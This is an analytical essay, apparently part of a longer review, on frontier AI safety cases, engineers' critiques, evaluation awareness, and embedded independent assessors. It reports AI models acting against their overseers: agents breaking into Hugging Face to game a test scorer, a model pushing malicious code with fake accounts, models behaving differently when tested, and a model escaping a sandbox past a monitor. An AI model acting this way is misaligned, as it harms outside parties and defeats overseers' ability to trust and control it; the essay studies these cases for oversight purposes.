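Clymer and colleagues had suggested a stronger remedy, a "risk case" that would argue the system is dangerous and that reviewers would read alongside the safety case. The International AI Safety Report later cited the recommendation. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities have already considered risk cases and rejected them. They add that the original proposal was for risk cases to replace safety cases, not supplement them.

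If so, the earlier rejection has little bearing on what Clymer and colleagues proposed. An authority might sensibly refuse to replace safety cases with risk cases and still find it useful to read both. The York paper is right that Clymer and colleagues described the idea in little detail and should have discussed its history.

Assurance specialists already do something very similar, using arguments for danger to test arguments for safety. In their review, Barrett and colleagues used established assurance guidance to write three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case could not justify deployment. They argued in turn that the company relied too much on test results, that it expected too much of human oversight, and that it had tested the product without giving assurance about the organisation and its processes. They also followed Leveson's advice to review a system by trying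 to show that it is unsafe.

### Did Google DeepMind misuse the term?

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse Google DeepMind of using safety cases in its framework both as a mitigation (a measure that reduces risk) and as a basis for setting targets. They quote the framework's reference to "a robustness target set based on a safety case". They argue that setting targets this way is backwards, because a safety case should show that a system meets a limit society has already set.

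The quoted wording is out of date and appears to come from the framework's first version, of May 2024. In February 2025, before Khlaaf and Myers West published their paper, Google DeepMind (2025) defined a safety case as an assessable argument that the company had reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. This definition is close to the traditional one. In version 3.1, the safety case supplements an assessment of residual risk. Neither the definition nor the current procedure uses the safety case to set a target.

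The old wording may not have been such a bad mistake either. A safety case should not be used to decide how much risk is acceptable, but it can help work out how strong a safeguard has to be. Suppose again that 100 people a year try to build a weapon with a model's help, and that anyone who gets past the safeguards has a one in 1,000 chance of success. If the limit is one successful attack in 10,000 years, the safeguards must stop 99.9% of the attempts, and this robustness target comes from the safety case's own argument. The company's main mistake was leaving out the limit on risk, which this calculation needs.

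The charge that the company treats the safety case as a mitigation has slightly more support. The current framework discusses safety cases under the heading "Deployment Mitigations", and in 2025 the company described the whole procedure as a "mitigation process". But its list of safeguards includes monitoring, user verification and safety training, but not the safety case. The heading is confusing, but under the current text the safety case helps the company judge whether those safeguards are good enough.

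A better criticism of version 3.1 is about how Google DeepMind decides what is acceptable. One factor is whether other companies already offer similar models. If a rival's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Safety engineers use comparisons too. Buhl and colleagues mention that European rail rules accept them, and that makers of self-driving cars often compare their vehicles with human drivers. But a comparison can show that a system is safe only if the system it is compared with is acceptably safe. Comparing a model with a poorly safeguarded rival can show at most that releasing it would add little risk.

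### Which changes are reasonable

In 2025, Habli and several colleagues published an alternative, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The approach covers the whole system and its social setting, for both narrow and general-purpose AI, and gives particular attention to new hazards from frontier models. It keeps older principles such as taking context into account and matching effort to risk. York's researchers therefore accept that safety cases have to change for general-purpose AI, but they disagree with the labs and their advisers about which parts can change.

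| Change from older practice | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A case for a model with many possible uses | Adaptation | Model-level evidence can support later cases for particular products |
| Arguments from what a model cannot do | Adaptation | Sound if the tests are good and the model stays below the threshold |
| An objective in words instead of numbers | Adaptation, if the words are precise | Reliable figures for the whole risk do not yet exist |
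| Attention only to catastrophes | Adaptation, if the title says so | Other harms then need procedures of their own |
| No case until a model nears release | Rewording | The case can no longer influence how the lab trains the model |
| An "acceptable level" that nobody defines | Rewording | Reviewers cannot tell whether the system meets the objective |
| Acceptance because a rival's model is as dangerous | Rewording | It shows little added harm, not safety |

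The critics would not all agree with the third row, so a lab that tried to satisfy one group of assurance specialists could still fail to satisfy another. Goemans and colleagues stated their objective in words because they thought a number would imply rigour that nobody could yet deliver. Feakins and colleagues accept arguments in words and expect many numerical methods to work poorly for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West want quantified thresholds, and they criticise the BIG argument, too, for lacking them.

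Buhl and colleagues give an example of a precise objective. In their illustrative case, risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 10⁻⁷ or more a year. No lab could show by testing today that its risk is below that threshold, but a lab could at least state which events it means, over what period, and what evidence would change its mind. Barrett and colleagues could not find a definition of "severe harm" in the Gemini case and had to supply their own before they could review it.

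Clymer and colleagues limit their safety case to catastrophes, with a threshold of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that level. By the engineers' definition, it would be a hazard however small the damage. A lab can reasonably write a separate case for catastrophes, as long as it does not present that case as showing that the model is safe in general.

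People who put a general-purpose model into products also need its safety case. A hospital that wants to use a chatbot has to make its own argument about patients and staff, but it needs the lab's evidence about the chatbot itself. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, conclude that customers would benefit from such component safety cases and that frontier developers do not currently provide them. Labs do not know every setting in which people will use their models, which gives them more reason to share the part of the argument that only they can write.

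## Do safety engineers misunderstand systems that learn?

Most safety engineers learned their trade on systems that people had designed part by part. Machine learning researchers could therefore answer all of the engineers' criticisms with one objection, that safety engineers don't understand systems that learn. The objection could mean that the engineers don't know how these systems differ from ordinary software, or that they know but still recommend methods that won't work.

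The main critics are unlikely to be simply ignorant of how learning systems work. Khlaaf led the safety evaluation of a language model at OpenAI, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede most of the relevant differences in print. It is also unclear who accuses safety engineers of this misunderstanding. Feakins and colleagues write that "one might argue" that AI researchers depart from older practice because advanced AI is so new, and they reply that lessons from assurance still apply, but they do not attribute the argument to anyone.

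The researchers they do name have other complaints. Greenblatt worries about bias in the people who write safety cases, and Bowen and colleagues worry about too little testing. Hubinger and Christiano, who both replied to Campos, did not make the charge either. Since no named researcher makes the charge, the fairest way to test it is to consider the best reasons anyone could give for it.

### No specification to verify

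Engineers verify software against its specification, but nobody writes a specification for the internal workings of a language model. If the model refuses one request and fulfills a similar one, engineers can't trace the inconsistency to a line of code that departs from the design.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept this. They write that developers of learned systems have to use "black box" methods such as random testing and red-teaming, in which they examine only inputs and outputs, and that these methods give very low confidence. Aviation's excellent record of verifying software depends on having a specification, so it should not reassure AI labs.

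The critics' best reply is that a safety requirement describes what a system may do to its surroundings, so engineers can write one without knowing how the model works. A hospital could require that no patient ever receives more than the maximum dose for their weight, and place a guard between the chatbot and the pharmacy to enforce it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards where an answer is hard to produce but easy to check, as with a dose limit. A short program can compare each dose with a table, and engineers can verify that program in the ordinary way without finding out why the chatbot suggested the dose.

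The guard would stop an overdose but let through the wrong drug at a permitted dose. Some dangers have no simple check. For example, deciding whether a change to a large program contains a deliberate flaw may take as much skill as writing the change. Engineers can leave fewer dangers unchecked by limiting what the system can do, for instance by letting an agent use only a few commands whose effects they understand. But each restriction makes a general-purpose agent less useful, which is presumably why labs are reluctant to restrict their agents very much.

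The engineers are also not trying to prove neural networks correct line by line. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that even aviation makes very little use of formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its specification. They consider proof stronger in principle than statistical testing because it covers every condition its assumptions allow. Feakins and colleagues are doubtful even about many numerical methods for AI.

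### Failures without stable rates

Safety engineers like to combine protective layers, but the benefit depends on how often the layers fail together. Suppose two filters each miss one attack in 100. If their failures are independent, the pair misses one attack in 10,000. If half of the attacks that get past the first filter also get past the second, the pair misses one in 200, which is 50 times as many. Filters that use models trained on similar data may well share weaknesses, so one in 200 could easily be closer to the truth.

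Bloomfield and Rushby give the same warning about ordinary software. They recommend adding a second, separately developed component, but say that engineers can't simply assume it fails independently of the first. Multiplying the failure rates of the two filters would make that assumption, and so go against safety engineers' own advice. Bloomfield and Rushby think a second component probably makes a system a good deal safer but adds much less to confidence that it is safe.

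The failure rates themselves are a harder problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports the company's searches of its own records for similar cases.

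| Records examined | Number | Incidents found | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests with possible internet access | about 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search, including training runs and other tests | about 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

These figures don't measure how often Anthropic's models misbehave. AISI had given one model a hacking task with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In the widest search, about 472 million of the records showed no sign of internet access, so the models in them had little chance to attack an outsider. The two organisations also counted slightly different things. A pump has a failure rate because its maker can state the pressure and temperature at which it will run, but nobody can yet describe an agent's working conditions that well.

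Bloomfield and Rushby's answer is to depend less on rates. They consider an argument from how something is built stronger than one from probability. In their example, an engineer addressing the fear that a civil reactor might explode like an atomic bomb could calculate that a melted core is very unlikely to form a critical mass, but it is more convincing to point out that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material for a bomb. Likewise, an agent on a computer with no outside connection cannot break into another company's systems, however often it tries.

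A safety argument that relies on a model having no internet access fails if the model is connected. In all four incidents in Anthropic's own records, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Somebody therefore has to check whether the model is connected, which is much easier than checking what it would do if it were.

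### Uses that nobody has listed

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the makers of a general-purpose model usually don't know the setting in which it will be used. They recommend working through representative applications in detail, because that is the only way to tell whether a proposed assurance method is adequate.

The weakness of this advice is that the hazards analysts find depend largely on which applications they choose. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves mention a well-known study of general-purpose models that considered healthcare, law and education. It identified threats to fairness, the environment and the economy, which differ greatly from the catastrophes on the labs' lists. Bloomfield and Rushby want an open assessment of many possible applications before anyone settles on a few, but they do not explain how to tell when enough have been assessed.

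Engineers can deal with an endless list of dangers to a nuclear plant by defining a design basis, because a building that survives the largest credible impact will also survive smaller ones. The same method should work for some features of an AI agent. An agent with administrator access to every machine can do whatever an agent with narrower access can do, so a lab that analyses the widest permissions has covered the rest. But a chatbot that comforts a distressed teenager and one that gives tax advice can fail in unrelated ways, so analysing one does not cover the other. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that it may be hard to find a set of events that covers AI well enough.

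They also want designers to plan for events nobody foresaw. Even a lab that does not know how customers will use its agent can work out how quickly it would notice trouble and how much it could undo. Because it can restore a deleted file from a backup but cannot recover a leaked secret, it should be far stricter about secrets. Variety and spare capacity also help a system survive surprises, although they cost money and may make it worse at handling expected events.

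Khlaaf and Myers West draw a harsher conclusion. They argue that training a model for general tasks gives it more ways to fail, and that no one can assess "general" safety. They see open-ended use as a reason to keep such models out of military systems until someone has assessed them for a particular job. This is reasonable for a weapon, since the buyer can insist on a fixed purpose, but it is little help to a company whose chatbot the public already uses for many different tasks.

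### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a bridge, an AI model might behave better when it is being inspected. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) warned that a model which recognises a test may respond differently in real use, and that many policies depend on the reliability of such tests. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or hide a tendency that further training would remove.

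This can greatly weaken the evidence from tests. Suppose one new model in ten has a dangerous tendency, which a set of tests would expose 95% of the time. If harmless models always pass, a model that passes has only about a 0.6% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose a dangerous model recognises the tests nine times out of ten, and behaves well whenever it does. A model that passes then has about a 9% chance of being dangerous, barely lower than the 10% chance before testing.

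In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that a model can recognise a test without acting on that recognition. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether the model treats a situation as a test and lets this shape a real choice. By cheema's account, that happened in 43% of the behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, 36% of those of Opus 5.5 and 32% of those of Opus 5. But cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

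A model that thinks it is in a test may also behave worse. In the most serious case from AISI's test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

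Test awareness also makes good results hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because their training had improved or because they were more aware of being tested.

The strongest reason to think the engineers' methods will not transfer is that their usual tests were made for equipment that does not react to being tested, whereas a model may recognise a test. But some of the engineers have the right principle for dealing with this. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much a piece of evidence adds to what people already believed, and whether it would fit the opposite conclusion just as well. A clean result from a model that may have recognised the test fits both conclusions, so it should count for little. They also separate what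 has been measured ("the model did no harm in 1,000 test runs") from what people want to know ("the model will do no harm in use"). Inferring the second from the first requires a theory of why the test resembles real use, and they say AI evaluation lacks such theories.

Engineers also leave a safety margin where the evidence is weak. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception by AI models, notes that the European Union's Code of Practice requires developers to include safety margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The requirement is sensible, but nobody yet knows how large the margin should be for a model that can tell when it is being tested.

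### Change faster than assurance

Unlike an aircraft type, which may fly for decades, a lab's best model may be replaced within months. A team that takes half a year to examine it may finish after most customers have moved on to the next one.

Evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one either. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists as a limit of its own argument that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected when it wrote about the problem in May.

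Bloomfield and Rushby agree that AI developers will have to update assurance cases much more often. They have worked on this for military software, whose buyers also want new versions quickly. In a programme funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency, they helped build tools that feed new test results straight into an assurance case. Some of the tools are still at an early stage, but Bloomfield and Rushby think they show that much more of the work can be automated.

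Automation can update the evidence, but people still have to judge whether the existing safety argument applies to the latest model. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that engineers reach extremely low failure rates only through disciplined, usually conservative methods and massive investment. A lab cannot expect that level of assurance for something it changes every few weeks. It would do better to base as much of the safety argument as possible on parts that change slowly, such as network barriers and the rules on who may grant an agent access, though it would still have to check that a more capable model could not defeat them.

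The labs also partly choose their own pace. Aircraft makers wait for certification, and Anthropic's pause in November 2026 showed that an AI lab can wait too. Karnofsky argued that competition puts a lab that waits at a disadvantage, but that is an objection to one company acting alone and doesn't show that safety engineers misunderstand machine learning.

### Is autonomous misbehaviour speculative?

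The critics are more open to challenge on their treatment of speculative risks. In 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West objected to the "speculative ascription of autonomy" to AI models. They argued that claims about risks from autonomy could not be verified and so had no place in a safety framework. They also described AI as a support or automation function rather than a weapon. Bloomfield and Rushby took a more moderate position, complaining that the companies' promises at Seoul concentrated on malicious users of "hypothesized future systems" and asking for everyday harms to be considered alongside existential ones.

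Caution had some basis then. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* also described the experimental evidence that models might scheme as preliminary. A year later, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test, in sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. Greenblatt (2026), one of its three contributors, summarised it under the same title. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer.

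This behaviour was autonomous whether or not the agents had intentions in a human sense. They chose steps that no person had asked for, kept going for days and gained access to another company's systems. That is now a documented hazard by the engineers' own definition. Besides the cases at AISI and Anthropic, METR documented dozens more across the major AI companies, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. Khlaaf and Myers West were wrong to treat autonomous misbehaviour as speculative, and a hazard analysis that left it out today would be incomplete.

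The larger fear that AI systems will pursue hidden aims against humanity is a separate matter. The agents were mostly trying to do well on their test, and the investigators found that they were only rarely motivated to deceive people. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed instances of four leading models sabotaging research. Still, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the incident "exactly what has been predicted" in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). The people who had worried about agents acting against their developers' wishes made the better forecast, which is a reason to take their other forecasts more seriously.

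People also disagree about what kind of failure it was. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI treats the problem as "mostly prosaic", a matter of better security and supervision. Some of the causes were fairly prosaic. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* blame the test, since by the investigators' estimate 30 to 40% of its target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. An agent facing an impossible task had a strong incentive to look for another way to score. But most people would not respond to an impossible exam by breaking into another company, so the agents' tendencies were also a cause. Safety engineers can accept both explanations, because a good hazard analysis would include both the model's tendency and the missing barrier.

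The incident strongly supports the critics on system boundaries. Testing one agent in one sandbox could not have revealed the danger, because it came from the connection between sandboxes. Suppose each of 1,200 agents, working alone, had a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way to cheat. About one would be expected to succeed. There is a 70% chance that at least one agent finds the method, and with a message board, all of them can then use it. Bloomfield and Rushby warned about this dependence between failures.

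The checking had a similar weakness, because the investigators mostly used an OpenAI model to read the transcripts, and versions of that model had taken a small part in the attack. According to passages that LessWrong commenters quote from the full report, an AI analyst failed to say plainly that one agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that this was deliberate. Even so, engineers ask for a second component that was developed separately, and a reviewer that tends to behave like the system under review is a poor substitute.

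Bloomfield and Rushby had also criticised the Seoul promises for concentrating on malicious users and neglecting harm that starts inside the system. They had in mind harms such as invented facts, and probably did not foresee hundreds of cooperating agents. But no malicious customer attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model as an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release, so a safety case written just before release would have come too late, if it had been written at all.

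The break-in at Hugging Face, the incident at AISI and Anthropic's four cases all began in evaluations, which are supposed to reveal danger before it reaches anyone. An evaluation of hacking skill is a hazardous operation and needs its own hazard analysis. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, which a safety engineer would have asked for at the start. Evaluation results can also mislead, because a model may appear to have a skill when it has only exploited the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

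Containment also has limits. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026), Verma argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) supports this. Developers often use one AI agent to watch another, and AISI found that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the report, describes an experiment in which models tried to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor examined only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, an early version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all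 the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. A stronger sandbox therefore blocks the easy ways out and forces a model to use methods that a monitor is more likely to notice.

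## Checks by people who did not build the system

Safety engineers don't let developers be the only judges of a dangerous system. For years, AI labs have invited outsiders to test their models, mostly on terms the labs set. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and let outside assessors work inside their offices.

### Four kinds of independence

An assessor can be independent of a developer in some ways and still depend on it in others.

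- Technical independence: the assessors did not build the system, and they choose their own methods. If they only rerun the developer's tests, they will repeat the developer's mistakes.
- Organisational independence: the assessors do not answer to the developer's managers, who therefore cannot steer them away from a problem or remove them for finding one.
- Financial independence: the assessors' income does not depend on whether the developer likes the result.
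- The right to publish: the assessors can tell outsiders what they found without the developer's permission.

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying systems and software, similarly distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. The right to publish matters more for AI than for aircraft. A regulator can ground an aircraft if someone reports a fault, but often no authority has similar power over an AI model, so publishing the fault may be the only way to put pressure on the company.

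Independent checks take time and money, so engineers ask for more independence where a mistake would do more harm. Suppose a developer leaves a serious fault in one release out of 100. A colleague who shares the developer's assumptions might catch half of these faults, and an outside team 90% of them. The colleague would then miss a fault in one release out of 200, and the outside team in one out of 1,000. If each fault costs $100,000, using the outside team saves an extra $400 per release on average, which would hardly pay for a day's work. At $1 billion per fault, it saves an extra $4 million. Higher stakes also put more pressure on the assessors, because a bad finding may delay a very valuable product.

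*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes detailed rules to keep auditors independent. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they audit, and their pay should not depend on what they find. People who move between labs and auditing firms should wait out a cooling-off period, and auditing firms should keep auditing separate from consulting.

An auditing firm should also avoid getting too much of its income from one client. Other industries typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of yearly fees. That would be hard to meet in AI because there are few frontier labs. A firm with five equal clients would receive 20% of its fees from each, and would need seven to get below 15%. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for AI may have to be higher.

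### The arrangements of autumn 2026

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six-person team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious users. It therefore lets outsiders see the information and publish their conclusions.

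Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require METR to make redactions but cannot veto its conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. METR gets more access and broader rights to publish than Anthropic's other evaluators.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026), describes their tasks:

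- METR examines the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, looking for behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed.
- Apollo Research investigates whether models secretly work against their developers or try to undermine safety mechanisms, and whether anyone would notice.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, monitors the training process and helps to improve the models.
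- Transluce, a research lab, checks whether OpenAI's own safety tests can detect deception, manipulation and other misconduct.

These are short projects with limited access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the reports and ask for a delay before publication, but a committee of its board can read the full versions. Apollo Research has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it could not examine.

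On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give outside assessors employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge. OpenAI instead presents the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz considers that claim plausible.

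Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers models that have crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, and the company has redacted so much that readers cannot properly judge the conclusions. The trust that oversees the company must approve the reviewers and can ask for further reviews.

Neither reviewers nor their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there. Reviewers must say whether the redactions were reasonable. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

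| Arrangement | What the assessors see | Who can redact | Who can delay or veto publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment chapter, on older terms | The internal Risk Report | Anthropic, any part | Anthropic could veto it |
| METR staff at Anthropic, October 2026 | Employee-like access | Anthropic, though METR may disclose that it did | Anthropic has no veto |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, November 2026 | What each task requires | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
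| External review under Anthropic's policy | The Risk Report, with only legally necessary redactions | Reviewers must leave out confidential information | The policy mentions no veto and asks for comments within 30 days |

Under all these arrangements, the company still decides whether to release a model. In an interview for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. Someone also has to make the companies fix what the testers find.

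OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can hold back a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), which tracks the nonprofit's control over the company, quotes committee chair Zico Kolter as saying that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that nobody had pushed back. This is encouraging, but the public does not know when or why the committee requested the delays, and a board committee is part of the company it checks.

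### What the companies removed

A few published reviews show how companies have used their power to redact. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing its open-weight model gpt-oss and made one material edit after OpenAI checked the review before publication. METR had mentioned differences between a published paper and an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had responded to METR's advice on clearer thresholds. OpenAI considered the draft confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR did not change its conclusions.

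Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had weak formal rights when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, because METR had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions.

Anthropic removed much more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which relied on much deeper access. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

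Someone who works inside a company sees more of its secrets than a reviewer who reads only its report, so the more thorough assessment was harder for outsiders to check. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see, so they have good reason to ask how independent METR is.

### How independent the assessors are

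Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of the labs' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for accountants applied to it.

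METR is in a stronger position financially. It relies on donations, and METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. But the labs have also given it access and tokens to use their models, and it cannot do this kind of work without access. A lab that disliked a report could therefore put pressure on METR by withholding access.

So far, METR has criticised the labs anyway. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR staff also spent three weeks at Anthropic and three weeks at OpenAI trying to defeat the systems that monitor each company's AI agents, and reported new vulnerabilities at both. This is good evidence that METR can be candid, but weaker evidence of what would happen if a finding threatened a major release.

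Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares its assessors to examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners represent a regulator, and a bank cannot send them away. METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it.

Goodfire's role raises a different concern, because part of its job is to help OpenAI improve its models. Goodfire may later have to assess the effects of its own advice if OpenAI follows it. This is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep auditing and consulting separate.

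Leaks are less likely when assessors use the company's computers, but the company may then be able to see which tests they are running. Leaks are a reasonable concern, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure environments in which the developer can neither watch nor influence the tests.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

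Assessors inside a company also need employees to speak to them openly. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

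The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way the company communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher might break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate safety work with an outside assessor. The public does not know exactly what information the three shared or which rules applied, so outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were justified. Even if OpenAI acted fairly, the case could make other employees more cautious, because people who are unsure what they may tell an assessor will probably say less.

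Clear rules would help. The protocols OpenAI published for its November pilot include a section on discussions with employees, and also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The dismissals may have prompted some of these rules, but a programme that brings outsiders into the offices would have needed them anyway.

### Audits by law in Illinois

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first American state law to require this. The governor signed it in July 2026, and its other provisions take effect at the start of 2027.

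A legal duty to be audited answers part of Gyges's objection, because a company that dislikes one auditor's report will still need an audit the following year. But it does not by itself guarantee that auditors are financially independent. Brundage and colleagues warn that other industries have repeatedly had problems when companies could choose their own auditors. After accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, the United States created a board to oversee the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

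Annual audits are also slow for this industry, since a lab that released a model every two months would release six between audits. Brundage and colleagues recommend annual or twice-yearly checks for things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture. They also want extra reviews after events such as a large training run or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of a model's behaviour in use.

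They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit can establish. The lowest matches the best practice of January 2026, when auditors still relied heavily on what companies told them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet has the technical means to reach the top two levels, so an Illinois audit in 2028 could meet every legal requirement and still depend partly on the company's honesty.

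### Banks, stockbrokers and reactors

Many of the ideas behind these arrangements come from finance. In a September 2026 essay that Gyges quotes, Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded assessors. Two months earlier, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, had proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment.

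Such a body could fine or expel its members, as the stockbrokers' authority can and METR cannot. But the stockbrokers' authority is also funded by its members, so an AI version would need protection against pressure from the labs that paid for it. Elon Musk suggested that companies test one another's models instead. Rival labs would have the expertise, but they would also benefit from finding faults and learning their competitors' secrets.

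Other writers drew on nuclear power and aviation. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework before leaving the company, published an essay in *The Atlantic* in October 2026, which Japan Today summarises in *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. Robinson blames recent mistakes on how quickly and flexibly people at the labs work. He wants careful planning and layers of redundant safeguards, so that one person's error cannot lead to disaster.

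This is mainly an argument for defence in depth, but an outside assessor can be one of the layers by noticing what hurried employees miss. Robinson also warns about models that recognise when they are being tested, but making assessors more independent will not solve that problem.

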